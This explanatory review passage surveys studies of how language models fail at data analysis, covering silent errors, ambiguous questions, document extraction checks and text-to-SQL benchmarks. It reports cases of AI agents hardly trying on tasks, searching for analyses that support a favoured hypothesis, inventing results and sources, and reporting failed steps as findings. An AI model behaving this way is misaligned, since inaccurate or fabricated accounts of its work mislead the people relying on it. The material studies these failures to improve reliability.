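A model can also calculate a quantity that is wrong for the purpose. Stoisser and colleagues took 61 machine-learning tasks and removed the sentence stating how the predictions would be scored. One task was scored on how well predicted probabilities ranked the cases, but an agent submitted yes-or-no answers. Across the five agents, 16–62% of runs on these tasks failed silently. These failures include runs in which the agent hardly tried, for instance by copying a baseline or predicting the same value for every case. A third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs were of this type. That share did not fall when the agent could ask about the scoring, so missing information can't explain all of the failures.

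Questions about causes are harder, because the right number can depend on a comparison that the data do not support. Suppose that someone asks how much a marketing campaign in North added to revenue. A standard method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. A model could use South as the comparison, since South has 90 in Q1 and nothing in Q2:

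$$(192 - 160) - (0 - 90) = 122$$

The arithmetic is correct, and "the campaign added 122 in revenue" is a clear answer. But it is valid only if North and South would have changed by the same amount without the campaign, an assumption called *parallel trends*. If the export omits South's Q2 orders, the 122 doesn't measure the campaign's effect, and no formula applied to these seven rows could reveal the problem.

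*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) argues that language models make this kind of error more common and harder to see. Analysts once needed enough skill to write the code for a causal method, and writing it made them engage to some extent with the method's assumptions. Now they can run the method by naming it in a prompt. The paper makes its argument with composite examples, which Ashton developed partly with AI help, and does not measure how often the errors occur.

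In one example, a health insurer asks a model whether a care programme reduced costs. The model runs a difference-in-differences analysis and reports a significant reduction with a narrow margin of error. But the comparison group comes from another insurance product with different claims-processing rules, and the data cover only two periods before the programme, too few to test for parallel trends. In another example, a state uses a model to evaluate a new reading programme from test scores, and the model reports a significant improvement. The state changed the test that same year, so the rise in scores reflects the new test rather than better reading.

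Ashton uses the term "confidence laundering" for presenting data in a way that makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A table of average costs before and after the programme looks like a description, but adding a coefficient, a p-value and a chart of subgroups makes the same data look like proof. Extra checks can make this worse, because showing that a result holds under several versions of the formula makes it more convincing but doesn't show that the groups were comparable.

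### One dataset, several conclusions

Many analyses involve choices with more than one reasonable option. Trying another version now takes seconds, and Ashton notes that the earlier attempts leave no record unless the analyst keeps one. Trying several versions can produce a positive result by chance. If no effect exists and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). Different analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

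In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) measured how much analytic choices affect results. They had four models carry out 4,946 analyses of three datasets, giving every run on a dataset the same hypothesis and the same definition of the quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for problems such as inventing results, estimating the wrong quantity or omitting a margin of error.

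The remaining 3,303 analyses still disagreed. One dataset was used to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the control variables, the type of regression and how to combine survey years. Human analysts disagree in much the same way. In an earlier study that Bertran and colleagues cite, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

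Each of these analyses may be sound on its own, but it is an error to report one estimate as if the data had settled the question. A list of known choices does not fully solve the problem. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from the runs did not fit the categories Bertran and colleagues had prepared, and in one example an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

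Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the model to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34–66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. These rejections reduced the gap but did not close it. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

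Other experiments on framing give mixed results:

- *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. The estimates barely moved. In one agent's runs, the share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which was within the margin of error. But that agent's verdict on the hypothesis flipped, so the bias entered at the write-up.
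- *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reproduce published results. The model came close to the original effect size in 24% of studies with neutral instructions, 24% when told to expect a robust result and 28% when told to be skeptical. These differences are too small to show an effect of framing.
- *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents the same medical evidence under different labels, including a vaccine, alcohol and an unnamed "exposure X". The label affected which analysis the agents chose and what they concluded. Clearer guidance about the right analysis shrank the difference for the model tested, GLM-5.2, but did not eliminate it.

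A likely explanation for the mixed results is that framing matters most when an agent has choices to make, and an agent reproducing a published result with the full paper available has few. If so, specifying the analysis in advance should help, as the medical experiment also suggests.

Choices made before the statistical analysis begins can affect its conclusion. Researchers often use a language model to label texts, for instance as positive or negative, and then run statistics on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) defines the risk in such a study as the probability of reaching a false conclusion when the researcher picks a model, prompt and settings at random from the reasonable options. This risk exists even if the researcher has no preferred result.

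### Questions with no answer, or more than one

*TrustDABench* tests whether models notice when data cannot answer a question. It started with answerable questions about tables and damaged the tables until no reliable answer remained. Human experts then checked the 1,205 tasks. A model earned a full point if it declined to answer or asked for clarification and gave the right reason. It earned half a point if it noticed a problem but gave a speculative answer anyway, and nothing otherwise.

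GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, at just 24%. It answered about two-thirds of the tasks without any valid refusal, and the other seven models did so on 80–96%. The models averaged 16.5% when information was missing, but only 0.5% when the table contradicted itself by giving two values for the same fact or using the same heading for two columns.

The orders table suggests why contradictions are harder to notice than missing data. If the status column is missing, code that looks for it will stop with an error. But if order B1 appears twice, with amounts of 120 and 102, and nothing shows which is right, the code still runs. Growth is 20% using the first amount, 9% using the second, and 84% using their sum. The model will detect the conflict only if it checks for repeated order numbers.

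In one of the two groups of tasks, silent answers made up 75% of the cases without a valid refusal. The other cases included runs where the model identified the gap but answered anyway. Warning the models about possible defects improved the scores significantly, but they remained low. The grading is somewhat demanding, since an answer that states its assumptions earns at most half a point, even though it might satisfy a user. More generous grading would not change the overall result much, because partial refusals were rare for most models.

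When a question is ambiguous, the data support several answers. Stoisser and colleagues gave agents two target columns designed to be equally plausible, so the error rates of 39–63% were roughly what guessing would produce. Even when agents acknowledged the ambiguity in their working notes, they rarely mentioned it in their final answers. At most 4% of final answers contained a warning that a user could act on.

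The researchers then let the agents ask one question before modeling, and another model answered it truthfully. The share of wrong targets fell to 2–24%. This is probably close to the best case, because real colleagues are less reliable and not always available.

Changing the prompt's wording changed how often the agents asked questions, but no wording got them to ask at the right times for both types of ambiguity. When the instructions encouraged questions, the agents also asked about tasks that were already clear. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions about the target tasks, 88% concerned style. When the instructions discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the ambiguous target tasks and none of the clear ones. But under those same instructions, when the missing information was the scoring method, GPT-5.4 never asked and Haiku asked on only 5% of tasks.

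### Failed steps retold as findings

A model can also report a failed step as a finding. Suppose a database query for the Q2 orders times out and returns an empty table. The model could report that North had no revenue in Q2, a fall of 100%, and suggest that a competitor had entered the market. In early trials by Bertran and colleagues, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results. Others repeated published findings from memory instead of analyzing the dataset.

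*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case from a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Every night, one job made a series of model calls to collect themes from about 290 notes, then one more to combine them.

1. A malformed character in a note cut off a request to the model, which returned the error "HTTP 400".
2. The program wrote its error messages to the same output channel as its data, so the next program saved them as if they were themes from the notes.
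3. The model that combined the themes received a list of error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, and there was no such crisis.
4. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The most important fix was to send error messages through a separate channel, which took one code change. Better instructions would have been less effective because the model could not reliably distinguish error messages from data.

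In another incident, the system gave a model a list of real research papers related to the user's project, but the prompt didn't explain why they were there. The model inferred that the project must have been released and announced the release, citing an invented source. Wu also describes a weekly review in which the model call failed and a simple backup script filled the page with leftover headings. The status file recorded the call as a success, and the review looked plausible enough that the failure went unnoticed for weeks.

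Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automated checks reported nothing wrong. Four involved fabrication. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and in about 70% of cases a person noticed the problem by reading the output. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none of these failures, partly because a failure that a test caught would not have qualified for the list.

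The study covers one system, whose sole owner classified the incidents together with the AI model that helped build the system. The study's percentages may not apply to other systems. But the chain of events in the Hugging Face case is well documented and could occur wherever a program passes error messages to a model as data.

In the longest incident, a backup failed for 60 days because the operating system denied access to a disk. It also denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Wu's tools now label a denied request separately from an empty result. Data analyses need the same distinction because a query that fails and a query that finds no refunds can both give the model an empty table.

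## Extracting data from documents and checking it against the source

The orders example starts from a finished table. Many analyses start instead from documents, such as invoices, research papers or court judgments, and a model has to build the table before it can calculate anything. The researchers who in 2025 accused the field of mistaking coherence for correctness were objecting to systems that skip this step and go straight from a prompt to an answer. The evidence, the reasoning and the conclusion then arrive as one piece of text, and a reader can't inspect them separately. The researchers proposed a workflow in which several agents divide the job:

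1. Break the question into parts. For the orders, one part asks for net revenue in Q1 and another for net revenue in Q2.
2. Choose a structure for the information, such as a table or a graph.
3. Find the passages that bear on each part.
4. Extract the values from those passages into the structure.
5. Verify the values against the source.
6. Answer each part from the structured data and combine the answers.

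A coordinating agent directs the work and can leave a part unanswered if the documents don't contain enough information. The researchers presented this as a conceptual blueprint, so evidence on whether it works has to come from pipelines other people have built. They also acknowledged that they had not solved how to detect when whole rows are missing from a table, since counting empty cells only finds missing values in the rows that are there.

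*Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) describes a similar loop. The system retrieves passages, extracts values and verifies them until no fields are missing, its confidence is high enough or it reaches a set number of rounds. Continuing until no fields are missing could be risky because some documents don't report every value, and each extra round gives the model another chance to guess the missing ones.

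### One record, from invoice to table

Suppose the orders come from a folder of invoices and credit notes. The invoice for order A3, dated 12 February, reads "Goods 40, delivery 8, total 48. Paid by card." A credit note from March records that the order was refunded.

The pipeline begins with a *schema*, a fixed list of fields and the values each may hold. Here the fields are order number, quarter, region, amount (a number, excluding delivery) and status (paid or refunded). The correct record is A3, Q1, North, 40, refunded. The extracting model must also copy out a supporting quotation for every value.

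A program then validates the format by checking that the record has all the fields and only permitted values. Another program searches the documents for each quotation. A second model, the judge, assesses whether the source supports the value. Each check can detect errors that the earlier ones can't. The pipeline repairs or removes any value that fails.

| Error | First check that can detect it | Why the earlier checks miss it |
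|---|---|---|
| The status is "returned" | Format validation | |
| The amount is 45, with the invented quotation "Goods 45" | Quotation search | 45 is a valid number |
| The amount is 48, with the quotation "total 48" | A judge that reads the quoted passage | The quotation is genuine |
| The status is "paid", with the quotation "Paid by card" | A judge that reads every document | The invoice supports the value, and the refund is in another file |
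| There is no record for A3 | None | There is nothing to check |

A program could at least compare the number of invoice files with the number of extracted records. This check doesn't work for research papers, because a single paper may report one experiment or fifty.

Format validation is easy, but it catches almost nothing except format errors. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026), a model extracted experiments from 1,026 chemistry papers while software forced its output to fit the schema. Every output was valid, but a second model examined 3,942 of the records and flagged problems in a third of them.

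Quotation searches have to tolerate small differences, because extracting text from a PDF changes spaces, hyphens and symbols. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) tested passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro had supplied as evidence for statements from climate papers. A search requiring 80% similarity found no match for 7.7% of them. Leaving out passages that interpreted tables or figures reduced this to 1.4%. The paper counts every failed match as a hallucination, but a description of a chart has no sentence to match, so some unmatched passages may be accurate.

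The tolerance can also let wrong numbers through. A 50-character quotation with one wrong digit is still about 98% similar to the original, so it passes easily. A search used to check numerical data therefore needs to match the digits exactly.

Judging whether a passage supports a claim is harder than finding a quotation, because a passage can be on the right topic without settling the claim. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a cited paper supports a claim. Adding passages that GPT-5.4 selected from the full text raised the score only to 83.3 out of 100, from 82.2 with the abstract alone. The verifier also began to accept some claims that the evidence did not settle, probably because the selected passages looked relevant. Its decisions were more reliable when the passages came from a structured search.

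### Precision, recall and the cost of removal

*Precision* is the share of extracted records that are correct. *Recall* is the share of records in the documents that the pipeline extracts correctly. The folder contains six different orders. Suppose the model extracts A1, A2 and B1 correctly, wrongly records A3 as paid, and misses A4 and B2. Precision and recall then depend on what the pipeline does next.

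| Action | Precision | Recall | Reported growth in North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 3/4 | 3/6 | −40% |
| Removes A3 | 3/3 | 3/6 | −25% |
| Repairs A3 | 4/4 | 4/6 | −25% |
| Removes A3 and, by mistake, B1 | 2/2 | 2/6 | −100% |

The correct answer is still a rise of 20%. All four outcomes omit B2 and therefore give the wrong sign, even though three of them have perfect precision. The list of tenancies that left out three of nine had the same weakness. Many studies combine precision (P) and recall (R) in an *F1 score*, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.6 in the first row.

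*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) reports a case in which checking raised precision but lowered recall. Models extracted limits, tolerances and other values from satellite test records, with a word-for-word quotation for each. A program checked the quotations, and for some fields it also required particular words. The abort limit, for example, required wording about aborting a test. The program blanked any value that failed. One model, Alibaba's Qwen-plus, then had 100% precision on all five inputs, but 53 of the 61 values the program blanked across the inputs had been correct.

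As with the earlier check on 1,000 answers, false alarms can outnumber real catches when errors are rare. Even so, according to the paper, a later check can detect a missing value but not a plausible wrong one. This advantage depends on someone looking for the blanks. In SQL, `SUM` ignores empty values without a warning, so a blank amount for B1 would again cause a silent error.

The satellite study also shows why a before-and-after comparison needs repeated runs. Asking for quotations introduced some errors and seemed to fix another, a wrong order of axes. But repeat runs showed that the axis order changed between identical requests, so the paper doesn't attribute the improvement to the quotations.

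Omissions seem to be a general weakness of extraction. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested several models on extracting data for meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. All the models had high precision but poor recall because they left out key information. Customized prompts raised recall by up to 15%, which checks on the returned values could not have done.

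### Citations in court judgments

A citation is easier to verify than most extracted data because it either appears in the document or does not. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used this in a pipeline for about 330,000 Italian tax court decisions. DeepSeek-V3 divided each judgment into legal issues and listed the facts, reasoning, outcome and legal references for each issue. They chose the model partly for its low price, and the cost was about a third of a cent per judgment.

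Fewer than 3% of outputs had broken syntax and fewer than 5% violated the schema, and the pipeline reran those until they passed. It then looked for every reference in the text of the judgment, trying up to three methods:

1. It searched for the reference as the model had written it, ignoring spaces and punctuation.
2. It converted the reference and all the citations in the judgment to standard identifiers and compared them.
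3. It searched for the document's number, and then for its year within 100 characters of the number.

Legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or identifier, so the filter accepted a reference to one only if it appeared both in the judgment and on a list of 182 principles that two tax lawyers had compiled. The same lawyers assessed the whole filter on 50 judgments with 264 references.

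| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Genuine | 7 | 226 | 233 |

The catch rate was 94% and the false alarm rate 3%. The check cut hallucinated references from 11.7% of the total to 0.9%, but also removed seven genuine ones. The two remaining hallucinations were court decisions whose number and year matched something in the judgment but whose issuing court was wrong.

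Of the 31 hallucinations, 20 were supposed principles. Twelve of those did appear in the judgment, but the lawyers did not recognize them as principles, so removing them corrected a misclassification. The result is a little less impressive for ordinary citations. The model invented 11 of the 235 references to statutes, court decisions and administrative documents, and the filter caught nine of them.

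A reference can also be genuine but irrelevant. After the citation search, less than 1% of the remaining references were invented, but only about 73% were on the lawyers' lists of references that mattered for each issue. Most of the others were in the judgment but did not help to resolve that issue.

The filter also could not restore what the model had left out. Nearly all the issues the model extracted were real (74 of 78), but it found only 70% of the issues one lawyer identified and 82% of those the other did. Some omissions were deliberate, since the prompt asked for the main issues, "typically one or two". Others reflect the difficulty of the task. On the 20 judgments both lawyers read, one found only 79% of the issues the other listed.

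### Physical laws as a check

Scientific data often obey equations, so a program can test several values together. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of solar cells made with perovskites, a class of crystalline materials. An earlier database, compiled by hand, stopped at 2021. The new one updates itself from new papers using a pipeline that includes Claude Sonnet 4, and it has added 7,816 devices from 2,582 publications.

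A program searches the paper for each extracted number and removes the number if no accepted form of it appears. For example, an efficiency of 21.3% passes if the text contains 21.3, the fraction 0.213 or the rounded figure 21%. An invented 21.4% would also pass if the text contained 21%, and the program does not check whether a number belongs to the right cell.

The physical check addresses part of that gap. Under standard light, a cell's efficiency in percent follows from its current density J (in milliamperes per square centimeter), its voltage V and its fill factor FF (a percentage that describes the shape of its power curve):

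$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{J \times V \times FF}{100}$$

Suppose a paper reports a cell with J = 24, V = 1.10, FF = 80 and an efficiency of 21.1%. The formula gives 21.1, so the record passes. If the model takes the voltage from another cell in the same paper, say 1.05, the formula gives 20.2. The pipeline discards records that are off by more than 0.2 percentage points, so it would reject this one. But if the model takes all four numbers from the other cell, they still fit the formula, and the record passes even though it lists that cell's measurements under the wrong materials.

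In the finished database of automatically extracted records, 99.6% satisfy the equation, compared with 82.2% in the hand-made database. But the pipeline had already removed records that failed, and the hand-made database contains many averages over several cells, which need not satisfy the equation exactly. The difference therefore doesn't show that the automatic records are more accurate.

The accuracy test covered 101 cells from 20 papers. Shabih and colleagues report precision above 90% in every broad category for Claude Sonnet 4, measured without the number search or the physical check. They expect these filters to improve precision but did not measure by how much. The filters may help least where they are most needed. The model's values for current density were already 96% correct. Its values for the duration of processing steps were 79% correct, but the equation does not include processing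 steps, so it cannot check them.

Determining the right answers was difficult too. Thirteen specialists annotated papers for the project, and all of them agreed in only 13% of cases. They often disagreed about which measurements belonged to the same cell, and the equation is meant to detect errors in that grouping.

### A second model as auditor

ChatExtract, an influential 2024 method by Polak and Morgan, used redundant prompts to make the extracting model go over the same data again. In the pipeline built by bin Javaid and colleagues, a different model reads the entire paper and checks the extracted data. They worked with papers on the chemical recycling of PET, the plastic in drink bottles. A single paper may describe dozens of experiments that use the same catalyst and solvent and differ only in temperature, time or quantities. A record that combines the temperature of one experiment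 with the yield of another is chemically plausible, and every number in it appears in the paper.

The extractor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, had to identify the blocks of text or tables each record came from. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, then compared each field with the paper, accepted or rejected the record, and proposed corrections with evidence. To test the judge, bin Javaid and colleagues used 24 papers with a hand-made list of 295 experiments. They compared the judge's verdicts on 296 extracted records with those of a simpler program that matched records against the list. People then reviewed 112 records, including all those on which the judge and the program disagreed.

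| Verdicts of judge and program | Records | Reviewed | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 233 | 49 | 49 |
| They disagreed | 51 | 51 | 43 |
| Both flagged | 12 | 12 | 4 |

(The 4 follows from the overall figure, which is that reviewers agreed with the judge on 96 of the 112 records.)

The judge did much better than the program where they disagreed, even though only the program had the list. The 85.7% agreement rate probably understates how well the judge does on a typical record, since the sample includes all the contested ones. Weighting the rows by their true size gives about 95%. But finding no errors in 49 accepted records is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% among the rest. Surprisingly, the last row shows that eight of the twelve records flagged by both checks were sound.

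False alarms also affected the corrections. Reviewers looked at 120 proposed changes and found that 59 fixed a real mistake, 57 replaced one acceptable value with another, and four were wrong. The paper describes 97% of the changes as right or harmless, but that figure includes the 57 unnecessary ones, which were about half of the total.

The real error rate in the full set of 3,942 records is therefore likely to be well below the 32.5% that the judge faulted. The judge accepted 67.5% of the records as written, proposed corrections for 30.5% and rejected 2.0%. Many of its corrections concerned the masses of catalyst and solvent. Papers often state these once in the methods section and then give only ratios in a table, so a model that reads the table alone can get the ratio right and the mass wrong. Bin Javaid and colleagues published the proposed corrections beside the original records and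 did not apply them automatically, so there is no accuracy figure for a corrected dataset.

Asking the extractor to cite its sources may have improved the extraction. The average F1 score was 0.716 without citations and 0.780 with them, but each average comes from three runs that varied considerably, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The citations were not always reliable, since 3.5% of them pointed to blocks of text that did not exist, mainly because the model had copied identifiers from the example in its prompt.

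The judge examines only the records it receives, so it can't find experiments that the extractor missed. The pipeline also removes charts before extraction, so the dataset lacks experiments that appear only in charts. The list of 295 experiments leaves these out too, so the recall figures for the 24 papers don't count them as missing.

### Checks on medical data

Medical researchers have tested similar checks on patient records and on *systematic reviews*, which gather all the studies on a question and extract the same data from each. Without a check, accuracy varies widely with the material. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, extraction systems got 73% and 75% of values right on two datasets and 96% on a third, but the numbers they extracted were still too inaccurate to rely on.

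In *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) measured accuracy after each of several checks. They ran a small model, Llama 3 8B, on a hospital workstation to extract diagnoses, test scores and treatments from the notes of 1,166 patients with suspected stroke. Two clinicians had established the right answers beforehand.

The model alone was 64.9% accurate. Format rules, such as requiring a stroke severity score to be a whole number from 0 to 42, raised this to 74.8%. The next check retrieved the three passages in the notes most similar to each value and asked the model to confirm or correct the value, which raised accuracy to 86.0%. Clinician review and further training on the clinicians' corrections brought it to 97.0%. The format rules don't involve comparing values with the notes, so a gain of about ten points suggests that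 many of the first errors were malformed entries, which a stronger model would make less often.

Most of the errors that reviewers found at the end were misreadings, and only 9% were values with no basis in the notes. The misreadings came from ambiguous descriptions, expressions of time such as "diagnosed several years ago", and abbreviations such as "CA", which can mean cancer or cardiac arrest. A quotation search would have missed nearly all of these errors, because the quoted words do appear in the notes.

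Another approach has two models extract the same data independently and then compares their answers, as two people usually do in systematic reviews. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on 23 variables from ten clinical trials. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 48 items from each of eight studies of repeat knee surgery. The accuracy of each model alone, and some of the other figures here, are calculated from the published counts.

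| Study | Each model alone | Values on which both agree |
|---|---|---|
| *Collaborative large language models* | about 87% and 88% right | 94% right |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | 85% and 85% right | 88–92% right |

In the study of clinical trials, the models agreed on 342 of 391 values. Disagreement between them flagged almost 60% of GPT-4 Turbo's errors and about 6% of its correct values. This is a useful check, and it needs the source only for a second extraction.

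The researchers then had the models criticize each other's answers on the 49 disputed values. The models came to agree on 25 of them, and 76% of those were right. This leaves 24 values for a person to resolve instead of 49. But the models now agree on about six more wrong values, which raises the error rate among the agreed values from 6% to about 7%.

The knee surgery study found less benefit from using two models. Its abstract states that at least one model was fully correct for 365 of the 384 items, or 95%, but the counts in its table add up to 339, or 88%, which is hardly better than either model alone. According to the table, GPT-5.2 gave a wrong or incomplete value for 56 items, and Gemini 3 Pro gave the right value for only 11 of those. The grading was strict, so an average reported without its range counted as only partly correct. Most errors came from leaving out small details in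 complicated descriptions, and the two models tended to leave out the same ones.

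## What running code fixes and what it leaves unchecked

Once the data are in a table, data-analysis agents usually run code to do the arithmetic instead of having the language model try to do it itself. The model writes a short program in Python or SQL to answer the question, the computer runs it on the data, and the model puts the output into words. Gao and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 as *program-aided language models*. Their version had no step for correcting a faulty program, according to a comparison in *SymCode* (2025), but current agents can read the error message and try again.

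A computer adds up two million cells as reliably as seven, and the program is a record that anyone can read and rerun, but the model still determines what the program calculates.

### Survey statistics with and without code

Dotter and Shao (2026) compared language models with and without code in *Trusting your LLM*, a study for the American policy research organization Mathematica. They wrote 35 questions about the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, and established the right answers in advance. Some questions were about population estimates and others about causal effects. In one condition, the models could write Python, run it on the survey data and revise it, while in the other they had neither code nor data.

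Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) report that models that could run code answered 75–92% of the descriptive questions correctly. ChatGPT 5.1 answered every causal question correctly but got some population estimates wrong. The other models' results varied even more on causal questions than on descriptive ones. Without code, errors were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion.

The improvement can't be credited to code alone, because the models without code also had no data and could only recall or guess. Dotter and Shao used that condition mainly to check whether the models had memorized the answers. To isolate the effect of code, both groups would need the same data.

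Code can run without an error and still give a wrong population estimate because it ignores *survey weights*, which give the number of people each respondent represents. Suppose a sample contains two renters who represent 100 people each and two homeowners who represent 150 each. Counting rows gives 50% renters, but adding up the weights gives the correct estimate of 40%. Poor documentation makes such mistakes more likely, and Nigenda and colleagues found that unclear labels lowered accuracy across models.

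### Two queries for the orders table

The same thing can happen with the orders table. This query returns 32:

```sql
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN quarter = 'Q2' THEN amount END)
             / SUM(CASE WHEN quarter = 'Q1' THEN amount END) - 100
FROM orders
WHERE region = 'North';
```

This one returns 20:

```sql
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN quarter = 'Q2' THEN amount END)
             / SUM(CASE WHEN quarter = 'Q1' THEN amount END) - 100
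FROM (SELECT DISTINCT * FROM orders) AS o
WHERE region = 'North' AND status = 'paid';
```

Both queries use the same growth formula. The second also drops exact duplicates and keeps only paid orders, as the question requires.

The database checks that a query's syntax is valid and that its tables and columns exist, then does the arithmetic. It never receives the user's question, so it has no basis for rejecting the first query, which would be right if the question were about gross order value and the two B2 rows were separate sales. Small changes to the second query can also produce wrong answers that pass these checks.

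| Change to the second query | Result |
|---|---|
| `area` instead of `region` | error: no such column |
| `'Paid'` instead of `'paid'` | runs, returns an empty value if capitals matter |
| No condition on `status` | runs, −4% |
| No `DISTINCT` | runs, +65% |
| Q1 and Q2 swapped | runs, −17% |

Even the correct query works only because the two B2 rows match in every column, which lets `DISTINCT` remove the second. If the table also recorded the time of entry, both rows would remain and the query would return 65%.

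Column names can mislead too. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. A query that counts the rows with that state in the location column returns 2, but the true answer is 213, because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the site's identifier.

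Only someone who knows the data could supply that fact, but the organization can write it down. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) argues for giving models such definitions explicitly, so that the models don't have to infer them from column names. For the orders, it would be enough to define net revenue as the sum of paid orders, counting each order number once.

### Wrong queries that run

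*TAHOE* (2026) divides the errors in generated SQL into syntax errors, which the database rejects, and semantic errors, which run but return the wrong data. In its example of the second kind, the user wants ties included, but the query ends with `LIMIT 1` and returns only one top result. Finding such an error requires a known correct answer or human review.

Letting an agent retry removes most execution errors. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), an agent answering questions about crime in Chicago repaired all 160 queries that failed at first. Four to six questions per run still had wrong results, mostly because the agent had read an ambiguous question differently or used different logic. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 also corrected its own queries. Apart from timeouts, this fixed every execution error except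 one undefined column, but it did not fix semantic errors.

Most of the errors that remain after running the code are silent, meaning the code runs but returns a wrong result. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model up-to-date information about a database's tables and columns. Of the system's queries, 13 failed to run and 174 ran but returned the wrong result, so 93% of the failures were silent. An estimated 60–70% of the 174 added up or grouped the data at the wrong level.

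The pattern is similar for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Reward Blindness* (2026) reports counts for four systems built on it. With a plain prompt, 589 of 684 wrong queries were semantic errors. In CHESS, the most accurate of the four, 490 of 497 were. The shares depend on how semantic errors are defined, though. *Semantic Layers* cites an earlier study that counted only misreadings of the question or the database structure, and these made up 36% of the errors on a similar test.

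### Current scores on turning questions into SQL

That test was BIRD, a widely used benchmark of questions about large, real databases. A query counts as correct if it returns the same rows as a human-written reference query. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent on BIRD and several other sets. They let it inspect the database and told it to run at most eight queries before answering. They also gave Opus the questions with only each database's name, so it had to write the query without seeing any tables.

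| Questions | Number | Right with the database | Right without seeing it | Reference query reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD (held-out sample) | 348 | 80% | 79% | 48% |
| KaggleDBQA | 185 | 76% | 79% | 53% |
| Spider-Realistic | 508 | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| New databases | 227 | 97% | not tested | not tested |

On the three public sets, Opus did about as well without the database as with it. Nobody can reliably guess the column names of an unseen database, so the model must have memorized much of this material. Scores on these sets are therefore weak evidence of how well it would query a company's private data.

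Memorization doesn't seem to explain all of the agent's ability. Memon and colleagues renamed every table and column in the BIRD sample and paraphrased the questions. On the questions they tested, the agent's accuracy was 73% with the new names and 72% with the old ones. The new databases came out after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized their reference queries. The 97% accuracy on them is encouraging, but those questions are easier than BIRD's, and AI agents did most of the checking of the reference answers.

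BIRD also includes an expert's hint with each question, often explaining a term or a formula. Real users rarely add one. In the orders example, the counting rule in the question serves as the hint.

### Errors in the reference answers

The people who write reference queries make the same kinds of mistakes as models. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) from BIRD and 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder benchmark. An AI agent looked for problems, then SQL experts made the final decisions. The totals include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries.

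One BIRD question is about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a K–12 column, which includes kindergarten. In Spider 2.0-Snow, one query swaps latitude and longitude, and several count repeated rows after a join. The most common problem in both benchmarks was a misunderstanding of the data or its structure.

Jin and Zhu then took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had errors and retested 16 systems. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, and it moved from seventh place to joint first, while two other systems fell nine places. So a wrong reference can make a system look worse than it is.

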